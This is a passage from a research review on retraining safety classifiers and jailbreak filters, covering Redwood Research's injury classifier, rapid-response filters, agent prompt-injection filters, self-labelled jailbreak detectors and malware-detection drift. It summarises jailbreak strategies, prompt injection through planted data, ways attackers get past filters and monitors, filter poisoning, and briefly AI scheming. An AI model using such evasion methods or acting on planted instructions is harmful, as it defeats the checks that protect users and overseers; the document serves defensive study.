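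Difficult examples have a clearer advantage where a program can check the answers. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, used reinforcement learning to train three models on school mathematics problems. Each model tried a problem several times and learned from the differences between its successful and failed attempts. Training on the hardest tenth of the problems raised accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points, compared with 29 to 36 for a random tenth and 3 to 15 for the easiest tenth. Easy problems contribute little because the model soon gets every attempt right, which leaves no differences to learn from. That explanation does not apply to a classifier trained on labelled examples. On the paper's outside test, which had only 15 questions, the advantage of hard problems over random ones was a single question.

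Hard examples often have a smaller advantage over a random sample than over easy examples. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), a study of machine translation, hard examples beat easy ones by 11 points but a random sample of the same size by only 1.3. The random sample already contained many hard sentences. Harmful items are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a safety classifier has more to gain from targeted collection.

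Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, report a much larger benefit. They retrained a small RoBERTa model on its original data plus a few thousand of its errors, which three other language models had checked. Its accuracy on MultiNLI, an inference test with text from many genres, rose from 54.7% to 72.0%, compared with 57.6% after training on 685,000 untargeted examples. But the untargeted set did not include the original data, so the two sets differed in more than the choice of examples. The starting score is also hard to reconcile with the results of Stacey and colleagues, whose larger RoBERTa model scored about 86% on MultiNLI after training on the same original dataset. Much of the reported gain may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

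Some recent work supports the idea that adversarial examples can help train models other than the one they were made to fool. In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking model produced altered images over several rounds. Training on them improved image-reading models of several designs, generally by more than training on unaltered images did.

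It is less certain whether more varied training data would make a safety classifier generalise. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that adversarial training of chatbots fails to generalise because small collections of harmful requests can't cover the diversity of natural language, and proposes drawing training requests from a generative model instead. But *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that more varied data did not reliably help guard models. The researchers added up to six further datasets of AI misbehaviour to the training data and measured how much misbehaviour the models caught in a dataset they had not seen. The guard models consistently got better at detecting scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. They did not get better at detecting other kinds of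 misbehaviour, and in some cases they caught less than before.

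## The injury classifier: adversarial training at Redwood Research

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, retrained a filter on its own misses while keeping the training set the same size, much as Kaushik and colleagues had done for question answering. Redwood had a more ambitious goal than the earlier studies. It wanted a classifier that would almost never let a harmful item through, even under attack.

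A language model read three sentences of a fan fiction story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier rejected the new sentence if it introduced an injury to a person or animal. After a rejection, the language model tried again, up to 100 times, until a sentence passed. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries as a stand-in for actions that would be unacceptable even if a future AI system took them only once. They defined injury broadly, to include illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. A sentence also counted if it showed that an existing injury was worse than it had seemed.

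### Four classifiers with the same amount of data

The researchers trained the baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each with a three-sentence prompt and a continuation. About 10% of the continuations contained an injury. They then collected attacks in three rounds, using a different method each time.

| Source of new training examples | Snippets | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
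| Attacks that contractors wrote by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Machine paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewrites made with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten attacks, the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier passed, and people labelled them. In the third, contractors edited injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

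The researchers trained each new version on the earlier attack data plus the latest. The added snippets replaced an equal number of ordinary ones, so all four versions trained on 166,210 snippets. In the final version, 18,910 of these (11%) came from the attack rounds.

All four classifiers rejected any continuation that scored above about 0.2%, so they wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. That would be far too many for most moderation systems. These errors did little harm here because the language model could write another sentence. Raters preferred the filtered continuations to unfiltered ones just over 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler agreed with his interviewer, Filan, that a story can continue in many equally good ways. He guessed that such a strict filter would reduce quality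 more on a task with less freedom.

The false positive rate was 25.5% for the baseline and 24.5% for the final version, so any extra resistance to attack did not come from flagging more harmless text.

### Time to find a new miss

Contractors then attacked the finished classifiers. The table gives the total time they spent divided by the number of successful attacks, with 95% confidence intervals. An attack counted only if other contractors agreed that it described an injury.

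| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time needed to find a miss in both cases. With the tool, misses took longer to find in each successive version of the classifier, including the two that had not trained on tool-assisted rewrites. Training on handwritten attacks and paraphrases therefore gave some protection against a related kind of attack, a limited form of transfer.

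Measuring how long attackers take to find a failure is cheap when failures are rare. The team estimated that finding one failure of the baseline system by random sampling would take about 30,000 labels and cost around $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8.

But the result depends heavily on the attacker's tools, and a better tool nearly cancelled out three rounds of retraining. Contractors using the tool needed only six minutes longer to get past the final classifier than they had needed without it to get past the baseline.

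The measure also counts all misses equally, and most of the misses the contractors found were borderline, with snippets that tended to imply an injury without describing one. One researcher rated ten misses from each classifier without knowing which classifier they came from, and found those from later versions somewhat less serious. But another researcher, attacking a classifier with the same tool, took about an hour to produce a continuation in which a character unambiguously dies. Doubling the time it takes to find a borderline miss may therefore do little to delay an attacker who wants a serious one.

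### Two or three misses in 2,447

On the random sample of 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 of them with an injury, each classifier missed two or three. Together they missed only four different snippets:

| What the continuation implied | Baseline | Handwritten attacks added | Paraphrases added | Rewrites added | Researchers' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newly mentioned character had died | missed | missed | missed | caught | clearly an injury |
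| Someone had probably died in the past | missed | missed | missed | missed | technically an injury |
| A wound might be worse than expected | caught | missed | caught | caught | arguable |
| A character had recently looked unwell | caught | caught | caught | missed | probably an injury |

The baseline and final versions each missed two cases, but not the same two. The final version caught the only clear injury but missed a doubtful case that the baseline had caught. This could be one repair and one new gap, or just the variation that comes with retraining any model.

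The test was far too small to show whether retraining had helped. With two misses in 2,447 injurious snippets, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.30%. If retraining had halved the rate from 0.08% to 0.04% without creating any new misses, the researchers would have needed about 19,000 injurious snippets for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Finding that many would have required labelling nearly 800,000 random snippets, and they had labels for 100,033, with at least two labels each.

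The miss rate on random snippets also differs from the failure rate of the whole system. If the classifier accepts only one in ten continuations of a violent prompt, the language model will make about ten attempts, and each gives the classifier another chance to miss an injury. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each prompt by

w = 1 / (share of continuations that the classifier accepts)

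They estimated the share from 100 other continuations of the same prompt. With this correction, the baseline system let through about 30 injuries per million sentences (confidence interval 0 to 70) and the final system about 22 (0 to 56). The true uncertainty was probably greater, because one undetected miss on a heavily weighted prompt could raise the estimate substantially.

A small test can miss such failures even when its inputs resemble real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explains that deployment often involves orders of magnitude more queries than testing. At 22 failures per million, a system that wrote ten million sentences would let through about 220 that describe injuries.

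Researchers have since developed more efficient ways to estimate rare failures. One, which Ziegler and colleagues had suggested for future work, breaks a rare event into more common steps. An event with a probability of one in 100,000 might consist of five steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the one before. Each step takes far fewer samples to measure than the whole event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of this method for probabilities as low as one in a billion. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimating rates of harmful answers with 5% of the samples needed for plain repeated sampling.

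Ordinary adversarial training uses only the failures somebody has found. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) argues that if developers had a good estimate of the probability of failure, they could train the model to reduce that estimate directly, including the part due to failures nobody has found.

These methods are harder to apply to a classifier's misses, because they need an automatic way to recognise the rare event. A program can detect a particular word in a model's output, and a second model can judge whether an answer is harmful. Recognising a miss requires the correct label, which in Redwood's task came from people.

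### Replaying the attacks on other versions

Among the early studies, the clearest direct test of displacement used the contractors' final attacks. Ziegler and colleagues grouped 1,584 tool-assisted rewrites by the classifier each was meant to fool, then ran all four classifiers on every group. The table shows the results for the first and last classifiers.

| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
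|---|---|---|
| Attacks made against the baseline | missed all, by design | caught most |
| Attacks made against the final version | missed nearly as many as the final version | missed all, by design |

The top row shows that the repairs worked on attacks of this kind. In the bottom row, the earlier classifier caught few of the attacks that fooled the final one, so the researchers inferred that most of the remaining gaps predated the repairs.

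This evidence is stronger because the attacks were chosen for having fooled the final classifier. That favours the earlier classifiers, yet they did almost as badly. In Dinan and colleagues' offensive-language study, by contrast, an earlier classifier caught about a fifth of the messages that had fooled its successor.

The result does not rule out that the blind spot moved elsewhere. Contractors started from violent snippets and, Ziegler told Filan, relied on a handful of strategies, so a new gap involving some other kind of injury would not appear in any of the four groups. Removing 18,910 ordinary snippets from the training data could also have opened gaps in ordinary stories, and the random test was too small to detect a slight increase in misses there.

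Doubtful labels may also have made some gaps look older than they were. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of attack examples, compared with 0.4% of random ones. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, labellers could not answer "unsure" for either test set, so many borderline attacks counted as injuries. If every version of the classifier passed a snippet that many readers would also consider harmless, the replay test would record that as a persistent gap.

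### The researchers' later assessment

In September 2022 the team published a more critical account, saying its original announcement had been too positive. The team had hoped to build a system in which no one could find a failure, but retraining had not reduced random failures, and egregious ones remained.

The team also suspected that much of the gain came from learning to recognise signs of the attack method. Edited snippets can have odd wording, and a classifier can learn to flag that wording without getting better at recognising injuries in normal prose. The doubled attack time and the replay result are both compatible with this, because contractors produced the test attacks with the same methods they used in training.

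The classifier had learned little from the attacks. After retraining, it still rated more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation data as probably harmless, with scores below 50%, although about two-thirds of them contained injuries. Retraining had raised their scores only enough to cross a threshold of about 0.2%. Repeating the attack examples three to five times in training made almost no difference.

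The team thought more frequent retraining might have helped. It had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, so contractors could keep using the same tactics. Retraining after each of several smaller batches would have forced them to find new ones. The 20-round experiment on ten passages supports this, since attacks on a regularly updated model produced the most varied examples and the best results.

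Redwood also wanted contractors to look for the most serious failures. Its instructions had rewarded them for lowering the classifier's score while keeping some injury in the text, which encouraged borderline examples. Ziegler preferred to define narrowly which failures count in testing, and to train the classifier to reject a wider range of content as a safety margin.

In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris, one of the paper's authors, later said that the project went "surprisingly badly" and made the classifier only somewhat more robust. He had also asked an Anthropic researcher whether the paper had helped with the company's later jailbreak classifiers, and the researcher told him it had not had much influence.

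### Whether a larger model would have done better

The classifier had only 304 million parameters, so many of its misses may have come from poor reading comprehension. For example, a sentence about someone's "past life" implies an injury only if the reader works out that the person has died. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to do substantially better but still have the same basic problem, since the best models of the time also misunderstood many things.

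One reader of the September account found that GPT-3, a much larger model, recognised the injury in one of the egregious examples when asked to go through the text step by step. A member of the team replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted a different model. A fair comparison would measure how long it took to find an injury that GPT-3 missed.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested the effect of model size more systematically. They attacked classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, using a program that added disruptive text to the end of each input, and retrained them. Before adversarial training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of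 every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, but each round took more computation.

Larger models' resistance also transferred better, up to a point. In a spam detection task, the researchers moved the disruptive text from the end of the input to 90% of the way through. The large models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the researchers moved the text to the beginning, no model reliably resisted it, much as Jia and Liang had found with their distracting sentences.

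At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, doubling both sides' computation made attacks succeed more often, although this advantage shrank as the models grew. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the data and found that the computation needed to bring the attack's success rate below 10% grew with model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times as large would therefore need only about four times as much. This estimate covers only one family of models and attacks of the kind used in training.

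*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guard models and found that smaller versions did better in two product families. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, and LlamaGuard-3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. All ten models were less accurate on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks, and the model with the highest overall accuracy had the largest drop, 57.2%. These comparisons did not involve retraining on misses, so they do not contradict the finding that larger models learn more from each example. They suggest that a larger guard model can still have gaps left by its training data.

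## Retraining a jailbreak filter on a handful of examples

Redwood Research added almost 19,000 attack snippets to its injury classifier's training data and roughly doubled the time attackers needed. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried to repair a filter after seeing only one example of each attack.

A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets a chatbot to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. Many developers put a filter in front of the chatbot to block such requests, so an attacker has to get past both. Peng and colleagues doubted that any fixed defence would hold, because people had publicly broken even strong ones within hours of release. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly repairing the filter, which they called rapid response.

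### From one attack to a thousand

Rapid response has three steps:

1. Developers find a few successful attacks by checking the chatbot's answers after it has sent them.
2. A language model writes many similar attacks.
3. Developers fine-tune the filter on the observed attacks, the generated ones and an equal number of harmless queries.

In the second step, the language model receives one observed attack and a different harmful request. It summarises the strategy behind the attack, then applies that strategy to the new request. Peng and colleagues had it make 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread over many kinds of harm. Sangfor's commercial system also generates variants of the attacks it observes.

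Many of the attempted attacks went wrong. One was supposed to ask for a bomb but asked for a device to warn a community of an emergency. The training set contained about as many attacks as were attempted, so most of these failures probably stayed in it, labelled as harmful. Training on them would make the filter block prompts written in an attack's style, whatever they ask for. That may suit a jailbreak filter, but it could also cause false alarms.

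### Six strategies and their variants

The benchmark has six attack strategies. Each has a variant that the filter never sees in training.

| Strategy | How the variant differs |
|---|---|
| A second language model rewrites the request until it works | Also disguises the wording |
| The request sits inside another task | Uses a different kind of task |
| The user asks the chatbot to relax its rules | Adds another instruction of the same sort |
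| A long prompt shows the chatbot many examples of compliance | Contains more examples |
| A conversation approaches the topic gradually | Also encodes the user's messages |
| The user encodes the request | Uses a different code |

For each strategy, the researchers used separate sets of 100 harmful requests to produce attacks for training, to test the same strategy and to test the variant. They put the same filter, Llama Guard 2, in front of three chatbots: GPT-4o and two smaller open models. They used another language model to judge whether each attack had obtained a harmful answer.

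The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that bypass the filter and get a harmful answer from the chatbot. It can be lower than the filter's miss rate, because the chatbot may refuse a request that the filter lets through.

### Results after one example of each strategy

Fine-tuning the filter reduced attack success by 99.6% for the same strategies as in the training examples and by 93.6% for variants of them. If 40% of attacks had succeeded before fine-tuning, about 0.2% would succeed afterwards with the same strategies and about 2.6% with the variants.

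The 240-fold figure is imprecise. The test of the same strategies has about 1,700 attacks across the three chatbots, leaving out one strategy that never worked on GPT-4o. With a starting success rate of 40%, a 240-fold reduction would leave only about three successful attacks after retraining, and one or two more would change the factor considerably.

When Peng and colleagues trained the filter only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, the attack success rate over both tests was 12%. It fell to about 1.3% with 1,000 generated attempts per strategy. Redwood had also found that repeating its attack examples in training achieved almost nothing. Developers who only add a miss to the training data may therefore get much less from it than those who generate variations first.

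The generating model's ability mattered less. Among models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, moving from the weakest to the strongest reduced attack success by about 40%, and some stronger models did worse than weaker ones.

Peng and colleagues compared fine-tuning with four other ways of using the same attacks:

| Method | How it uses the attacks | Performance on variants |
|---|---|---|
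| Fine-tuned filter | Trains the filter on them | Best of the five, with a small loss |
| Pattern-matching rules | A language model writes text patterns that match them | Much worse than on the same strategies |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical representations of the text | Much worse than on the same strategies |
| Examples in the filter's prompt | Shows the filter the five most similar attacks | Smaller loss than the rules |
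| Added reminder | Adds text to the user's message that reminds the chatbot of its principles | Sometimes better than on the same strategies |

After one example of each strategy, the rules cut the success of attacks using those strategies more than 15-fold. But a language model had revised each rule until it matched a particular attack and no harmless query in a fixed set. This process favours rules tied to an attack's wording, which a variant can change. The fine-tuned filter can also respond to a prompt's purpose, which may be why its performance fell less on variants. Observing more attacks generally improved defence against both the original strategies and their variants.

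All five methods made the system refuse more harmless queries, but fine-tuning added very few refusals. The researchers had set the fine-tuned filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. The fall in attack success therefore did not come from flagging more queries of every kind.

However, the harmless queries were easy. They came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and two moderation tools had already screened out inappropriate content. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the filter handles harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as a chemistry student's question about a toxic compound.

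Training and test queries also came from the same collection, so the filter could learn to recognise WildChat queries. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the low refusal rate. Fomin found that such shortcuts are hard to remove, since neither reweighting the examples nor adversarial training closed the gap between datasets used in training and those left out.

### How new the variants were

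Peng and colleagues describe the variants as "out-of-distribution", meaning that they differ from the training data. But four of the six keep the original attack and add to or extend it, so a filter that recognises the original has a good chance of recognising the variant. Only the other two replace a central part of the attack, with a different task or a different code.

Some of the variants' new features were also already in the filter's training data, because it trained on all six strategies at once. One strategy already used encoded text, which another strategy's variant adds, and one used the same kinds of disguised wording as another's variant.

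The 15-fold reduction therefore shows that retraining can generalise within an attack family. It doesn't show that retraining generalises to new families, because every family in the test was also in the training data. Measuring that would have required leaving one of the six families out of training. The test also can't show whether retraining moved the blind spot, because it didn't include a set of plain harmful requests that the old filter caught and the new one might miss.

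No one attacked the retrained filter, either. The researchers chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can see which attempts fail and change them, as automated attackers do in later experiments with repeated rounds. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair works may find ways to exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that an attacker can make the retrained filter worse by planting examples.

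### Leaving out a whole type of attack

In June 2026, researchers used a stricter design to test a filter for AI agents. The agents read emails, calendars and other business data through software tools, so an attacker who can place text in that data may be able to steer them. The filter reads what each tool returns and flags planted text. The researchers trained a separate version of the filter on each pair of the three attack types, then tested it on the type left out.

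| Type left out of training | Attacks caught | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the user a misleading link | 127 of 146 | 87.0% | 82–92% |
| The agent puts the attacker's text in a message | 156 of 176 | 88.6% | 84–93% |
| The agent sends a message to the wrong recipient | 276 of 338 | 81.7% | 77–86% |

When trained on two of the three attack types, the filter missed between 11% and 18% of attacks of the third type. A version trained on all three missed one of 133 attacks in a separate test on applications absent from its training data. The tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on two types gives much of the protection against the third while leaving a sizeable gap.

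This is evidence of transfer, but between closely related types of attack. In all three, the attacker hides text in business data and exploits something the user left unspecified, such as who should receive a reply. The same two language models wrote the training attacks for all three types, which differ mainly in what the agent does as a result. The researchers concluded that the filter had learned surface features common to the three types. It might do much worse on an attack without those features.

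In an earlier version of the experiment, recall was above 99% for every omitted type. The researchers say that, without a stricter labelling rule, a quarter to a half of the items labelled as attacks would be routine confirmations and error messages with no planted text. A classifier could recognise these by their format. The later version applied the stricter rule, but it also used a larger model and different training data, so the rule may not explain all of the fall in recall.

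Near-perfect results in tests of this kind, such as those in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, therefore need checking for shortcuts.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports far worse results. It trained classifiers on language models' internal activations, leaving out one of ten successful attack methods at a time. The classifiers were usually less than 70% accurate on the omitted method and often did worse than guessing. Their task was harder than a filter's, though, because they had to predict which jailbreaks would succeed. They did consistently better on one language model, which had no safety training.

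### Speed as a substitute for transfer

Even a local repair can prevent most of the harm if it comes early enough. Peng and colleagues argue that this depends on how soon developers discover a jailbreak, how quickly they can update the filter, and how much damage an attacker can do in the meantime. Rapid response therefore suits misuse that requires many answers over a long period, but it comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

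Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) applies this reasoning to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company expects someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. It admits that its safeguards give less protection where a little guidance would be enough.

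Anthropic looks for jailbreaks by running classifiers on conversations afterwards, which allows more time and computing power than a live filter has. It also pays up to $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks that work across many questions, and hires outside companies to watch forums and black markets.

Attackers can also work quickly. In a public challenge against earlier versions of the classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four took an estimated average of 50 hours each. A very skilled attacker might therefore find a new jailbreak about as fast as Anthropic could block the last one. The deployed classifiers could be easier to get past, because they are smaller and Anthropic set them to raise fewer false alarms.

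Some attacks expose a weakness that adjusting the classifier cannot fix. Anthropic expects these attacks to require new defences that take weeks to months to develop, about as long as the misuse it is trying to prevent would take.

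## A jailbreak detector retrained weekly as attacks changed

Rapid response depends on somebody noticing successful attacks soon after they appear. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested a less labour-intensive routine, in which a jailbreak detector labels each week's prompts and then trains on its own labels. They also built a second detector to look for attacks the first might miss.

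### A partly simulated timeline

Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated February to December 2023. The harmless queries come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come mainly from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers checked these by hand and threw out most of the prompts that an earlier dataset had labelled as jailbreaks.

The other 3,000 are simulated. On a website called JailbreakChat, people posted and voted on general-purpose jailbreaks, which work with many different harmful requests. The researchers used 188 archived copies of the site to track the votes for 76 jailbreaks, and drew ten for each day. On average, half the draws represented novices, who favour the jailbreaks with the most votes, and half represented experienced users, who favour those gaining votes fastest. The researchers paired each draw with a different harmful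 request.

The timeline therefore follows real changes in popularity, but the traffic is not real. Each of the 76 jailbreaks appears about 40 times on average, so the detector often meets the same jailbreak again with a different request. The researchers also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get round it, so their results show how a detector copes with drift but not how it would cope with deliberate evasion.

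### Decay and weekly retraining

The detector was a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on human-labelled data from the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a version that was never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

In the retraining experiment, the current detector labelled each week's prompts. The researchers added the labelled prompts to all the earlier data and trained a new detector for the following week. Over the whole period, this self-trained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.2% for the fixed one, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with a correct human label for every prompt also gave a miss rate of 0.3%.

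Of the roughly 3,500 jailbreaks after the first month, the fixed detector missed about 150 and the retrained one about ten. The size of the gain is uncertain because the fixed detector's result had a confidence interval of two percentage points either way, but even at the lower end, it would have missed seven times as many as the retrained one.

The comparison holds the false positive rate constant, but in practice an operator must choose the threshold before seeing the traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a threshold set on one collection of harmless prompts may give a different false positive rate when the harmless traffic changes.

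### When self-labelling failed

Self-labelling matched human labelling only under favourable conditions. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Setting | Never retrained | Self-labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
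| One week, retraining every month | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One week, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| One month, weekly, using only the least certain half of the data | 2.0% | 2.2% | – |
| One month, weekly, using only the least certain tenth | 2.0% | 3.2% | – |
| One month, weekly, with a model a third of the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| One month, weekly, training only a final layer | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

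With only a week of human-labelled data to start from, retraining the detector on its own labels worked worse than not retraining it, and retraining less often made the results worse still. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining cut misses from 4.5% to 2.7%, but monthly retraining made almost no difference. With a full month of initial data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining in the last month of the timeline.

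The researchers ran each variation only once, and most of the differences between the first two columns are small enough to be due to chance. The gap between self-labels and human labels is larger and more consistent.

Training on only the items the detector was least certain about saved computation but removed the benefit. The detector labelled those items itself, whereas in active learning a person labels them, and they were the ones it was most likely to get wrong.

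### Why a detector can learn from its own labels

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) explains when training a classifier on its own labels works. Suppose a classifier separates two classes with a margin, a gap between its boundary and the nearest items. If every item then shifts by less than the margin, the classifier still labels them all correctly. Retraining on those labels restores the margin, so the new classifier can handle another such shift. Without retraining, some items would eventually cross the old boundary.

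Once the classifier makes mistakes, they can multiply. For classifiers with a straight boundary, the proof limits how much one update can increase the loss, a measure of error that also counts items too close to the boundary. Leaving aside terms for limited data and for classes that no boundary can fully separate, the update multiplies the loss by at most

2 / (1 − shift / margin)

When the shift is half the margin, this factor is 4. In some cases the loss does grow exponentially with the number of updates. A detector that starts with few errors therefore has a large advantage, which fits the poor results after only one week of human labels.

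The same researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, rotated by up to 60 degrees. A classifier trained on nearly upright digits got 32% of the most rotated ones right. When it learned from its own labels as the angle slowly increased, it reached 88%. Self-labelling reached only 33.5% in another version, where the angle jumped to between 55 and 60 degrees but the share of rotated images rose slowly. By the same logic, an unfamiliar attack family doesn't become learnable just because it spreads gradually.

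Much of the change in the jailbreak timeline was also a change in how often the same fixed prompts appeared. Training the detector on its own labels probably worked because new jailbreaks resembled old ones. Even the detector that was never retrained caught about 95% of them in the last month. If the detector flags 36 of 40 copies of a new jailbreak, its labels are mostly right, and training on them can teach it to catch the other four. But if it confidently passes all 40, they are added to the training data as harmless examples, and the next version learns to pass them too.

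*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that the complexity of jailbreaks outside the laboratory stayed within limits over time and was not much higher than that of ordinary conversations. This is some evidence that these jailbreaks change slowly, but a new jailbreak can look nothing like the old ones without being more complex.

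### The same decay in malware detection

Malware researchers had already studied this kind of decay. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on a year of data and saw its F1 score fall from 99 to 76 within six months. Over seven years, a fixed classifier missed 38% of malware on average. When people labelled 200 apps a month for retraining, the best existing method of choosing the apps reduced this to 14%, and the researchers' own method reduced it to 9%.

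Their method measures how well a new app's predicted label fits its similarity to known harmless and malicious apps, and sends the worst fits to analysts. In one case, it selected apps from the malware family causing the most misses, while the older method had not selected them.

Malware authors modify their programs to evade detection, which the jailbreak study rules out by assumption. Its slow decay may therefore be unusually favourable.

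Self-labelling has a worse record with malware. *DroidEvolver*, an Android malware detector that updated itself on its own labels, did well on a dataset with nearly equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps. Its performance collapsed when *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) corrected biases in the test, including this unrealistic balance. According to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), the detector's wrong labels had reinforced themselves, a failure called self-poisoning. An improved version also deteriorated quickly when it relied only on its own labels.

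The jailbreak data have a similar weakness, because about 17% of the prompts are jailbreaks, far more than in ordinary traffic. If a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% labels these data, only about 0.5% of the prompts it marks as jailbreaks are harmless. That share would be far higher in ordinary traffic, so self-labelling could work much less well there, even with the same detector.

Alam and colleagues tried to prevent self-poisoning by training only on labels the classifier is confident about. Malware changes more than harmless software, so classifiers tend to be less confident about it, and a single confidence cut-off would exclude much of the changed malware. They therefore set a separate, adjustable cut-off for each class, and their method beat other self-labelling methods on five datasets. *LFreeDA* (2025), which also removes doubtful self-labels, matched methods that had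 correct labels for 300 new samples. But a confidence cut-off can't remove a wrong label assigned with high confidence. *MORPH* (Alam and colleagues, 2024) instead combines self-labels with human labels for selected items.

### Judging a prompt by its effect

Piet and colleagues designed their second detector, which they call active monitoring, to find jailbreaks by what they do to a chatbot's answers. It needs no training on jailbreaks and works in four steps:

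1. A moderation tool checks whether the chatbot gave a harmful answer. If it did not, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request.
3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small chatbot.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt.

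The last step distinguishes a general-purpose jailbreak from a prompt that happened to get one harmful answer. With the second kind of prompt, the small chatbot will usually refuse the new requests or keep producing the same kind of harm.

The researchers considered using the first detector for step 1 instead of the moderation tool, but rejected this because active monitoring would then never examine the prompts that the first detector had missed.

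At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, and 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all attempts. But active monitoring did better on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the dataset. Among those that produced harmful answers, it caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

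If these attacks had appeared in the timeline, the self-trained detector would have labelled most of them harmless and trained on those labels. The researchers did not run the fixed detector on them, so it is unclear whether months of retraining had affected how many the self-trained detector missed.

In the original dataset, 57% of the self-trained detector's misses had produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught 75% of these. However, a miss rate of 0.2% implies only about seven misses in total, so the 75% may be three out of four.

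The second detector can also overlook weak jailbreaks and those written for a single request, and it never tests a prompt if the moderation tool doesn't recognise the answer as harmful. The researchers thought its false positive rate might be too high for automatic retraining, but suggested using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts.

### Signals that fail on different items

A second detector helps find misses if it catches items that the first one passes, even if it is less accurate overall. Active monitoring missed more of the familiar jailbreaks but found many of the unfamiliar attacks because it did not depend on their wording. A more accurate detector trained on the same data as the first might find almost nothing new, because it would tend to miss the same items.

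Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, looked for attacks by comparing two classifiers' scores. Leong designed attacks to fool only the first classifier, which scored 49 of them as safe. Disagreement with Llama Guard exposed 37 of these, and disagreement with the best alternative exposed 46. In another test, an attacker with full access to two related classifiers tried to fool both and succeeded in 11 of 20 cases. Two classifiers that fail on different items today may therefore start failing on the same ones once attackers know about both.

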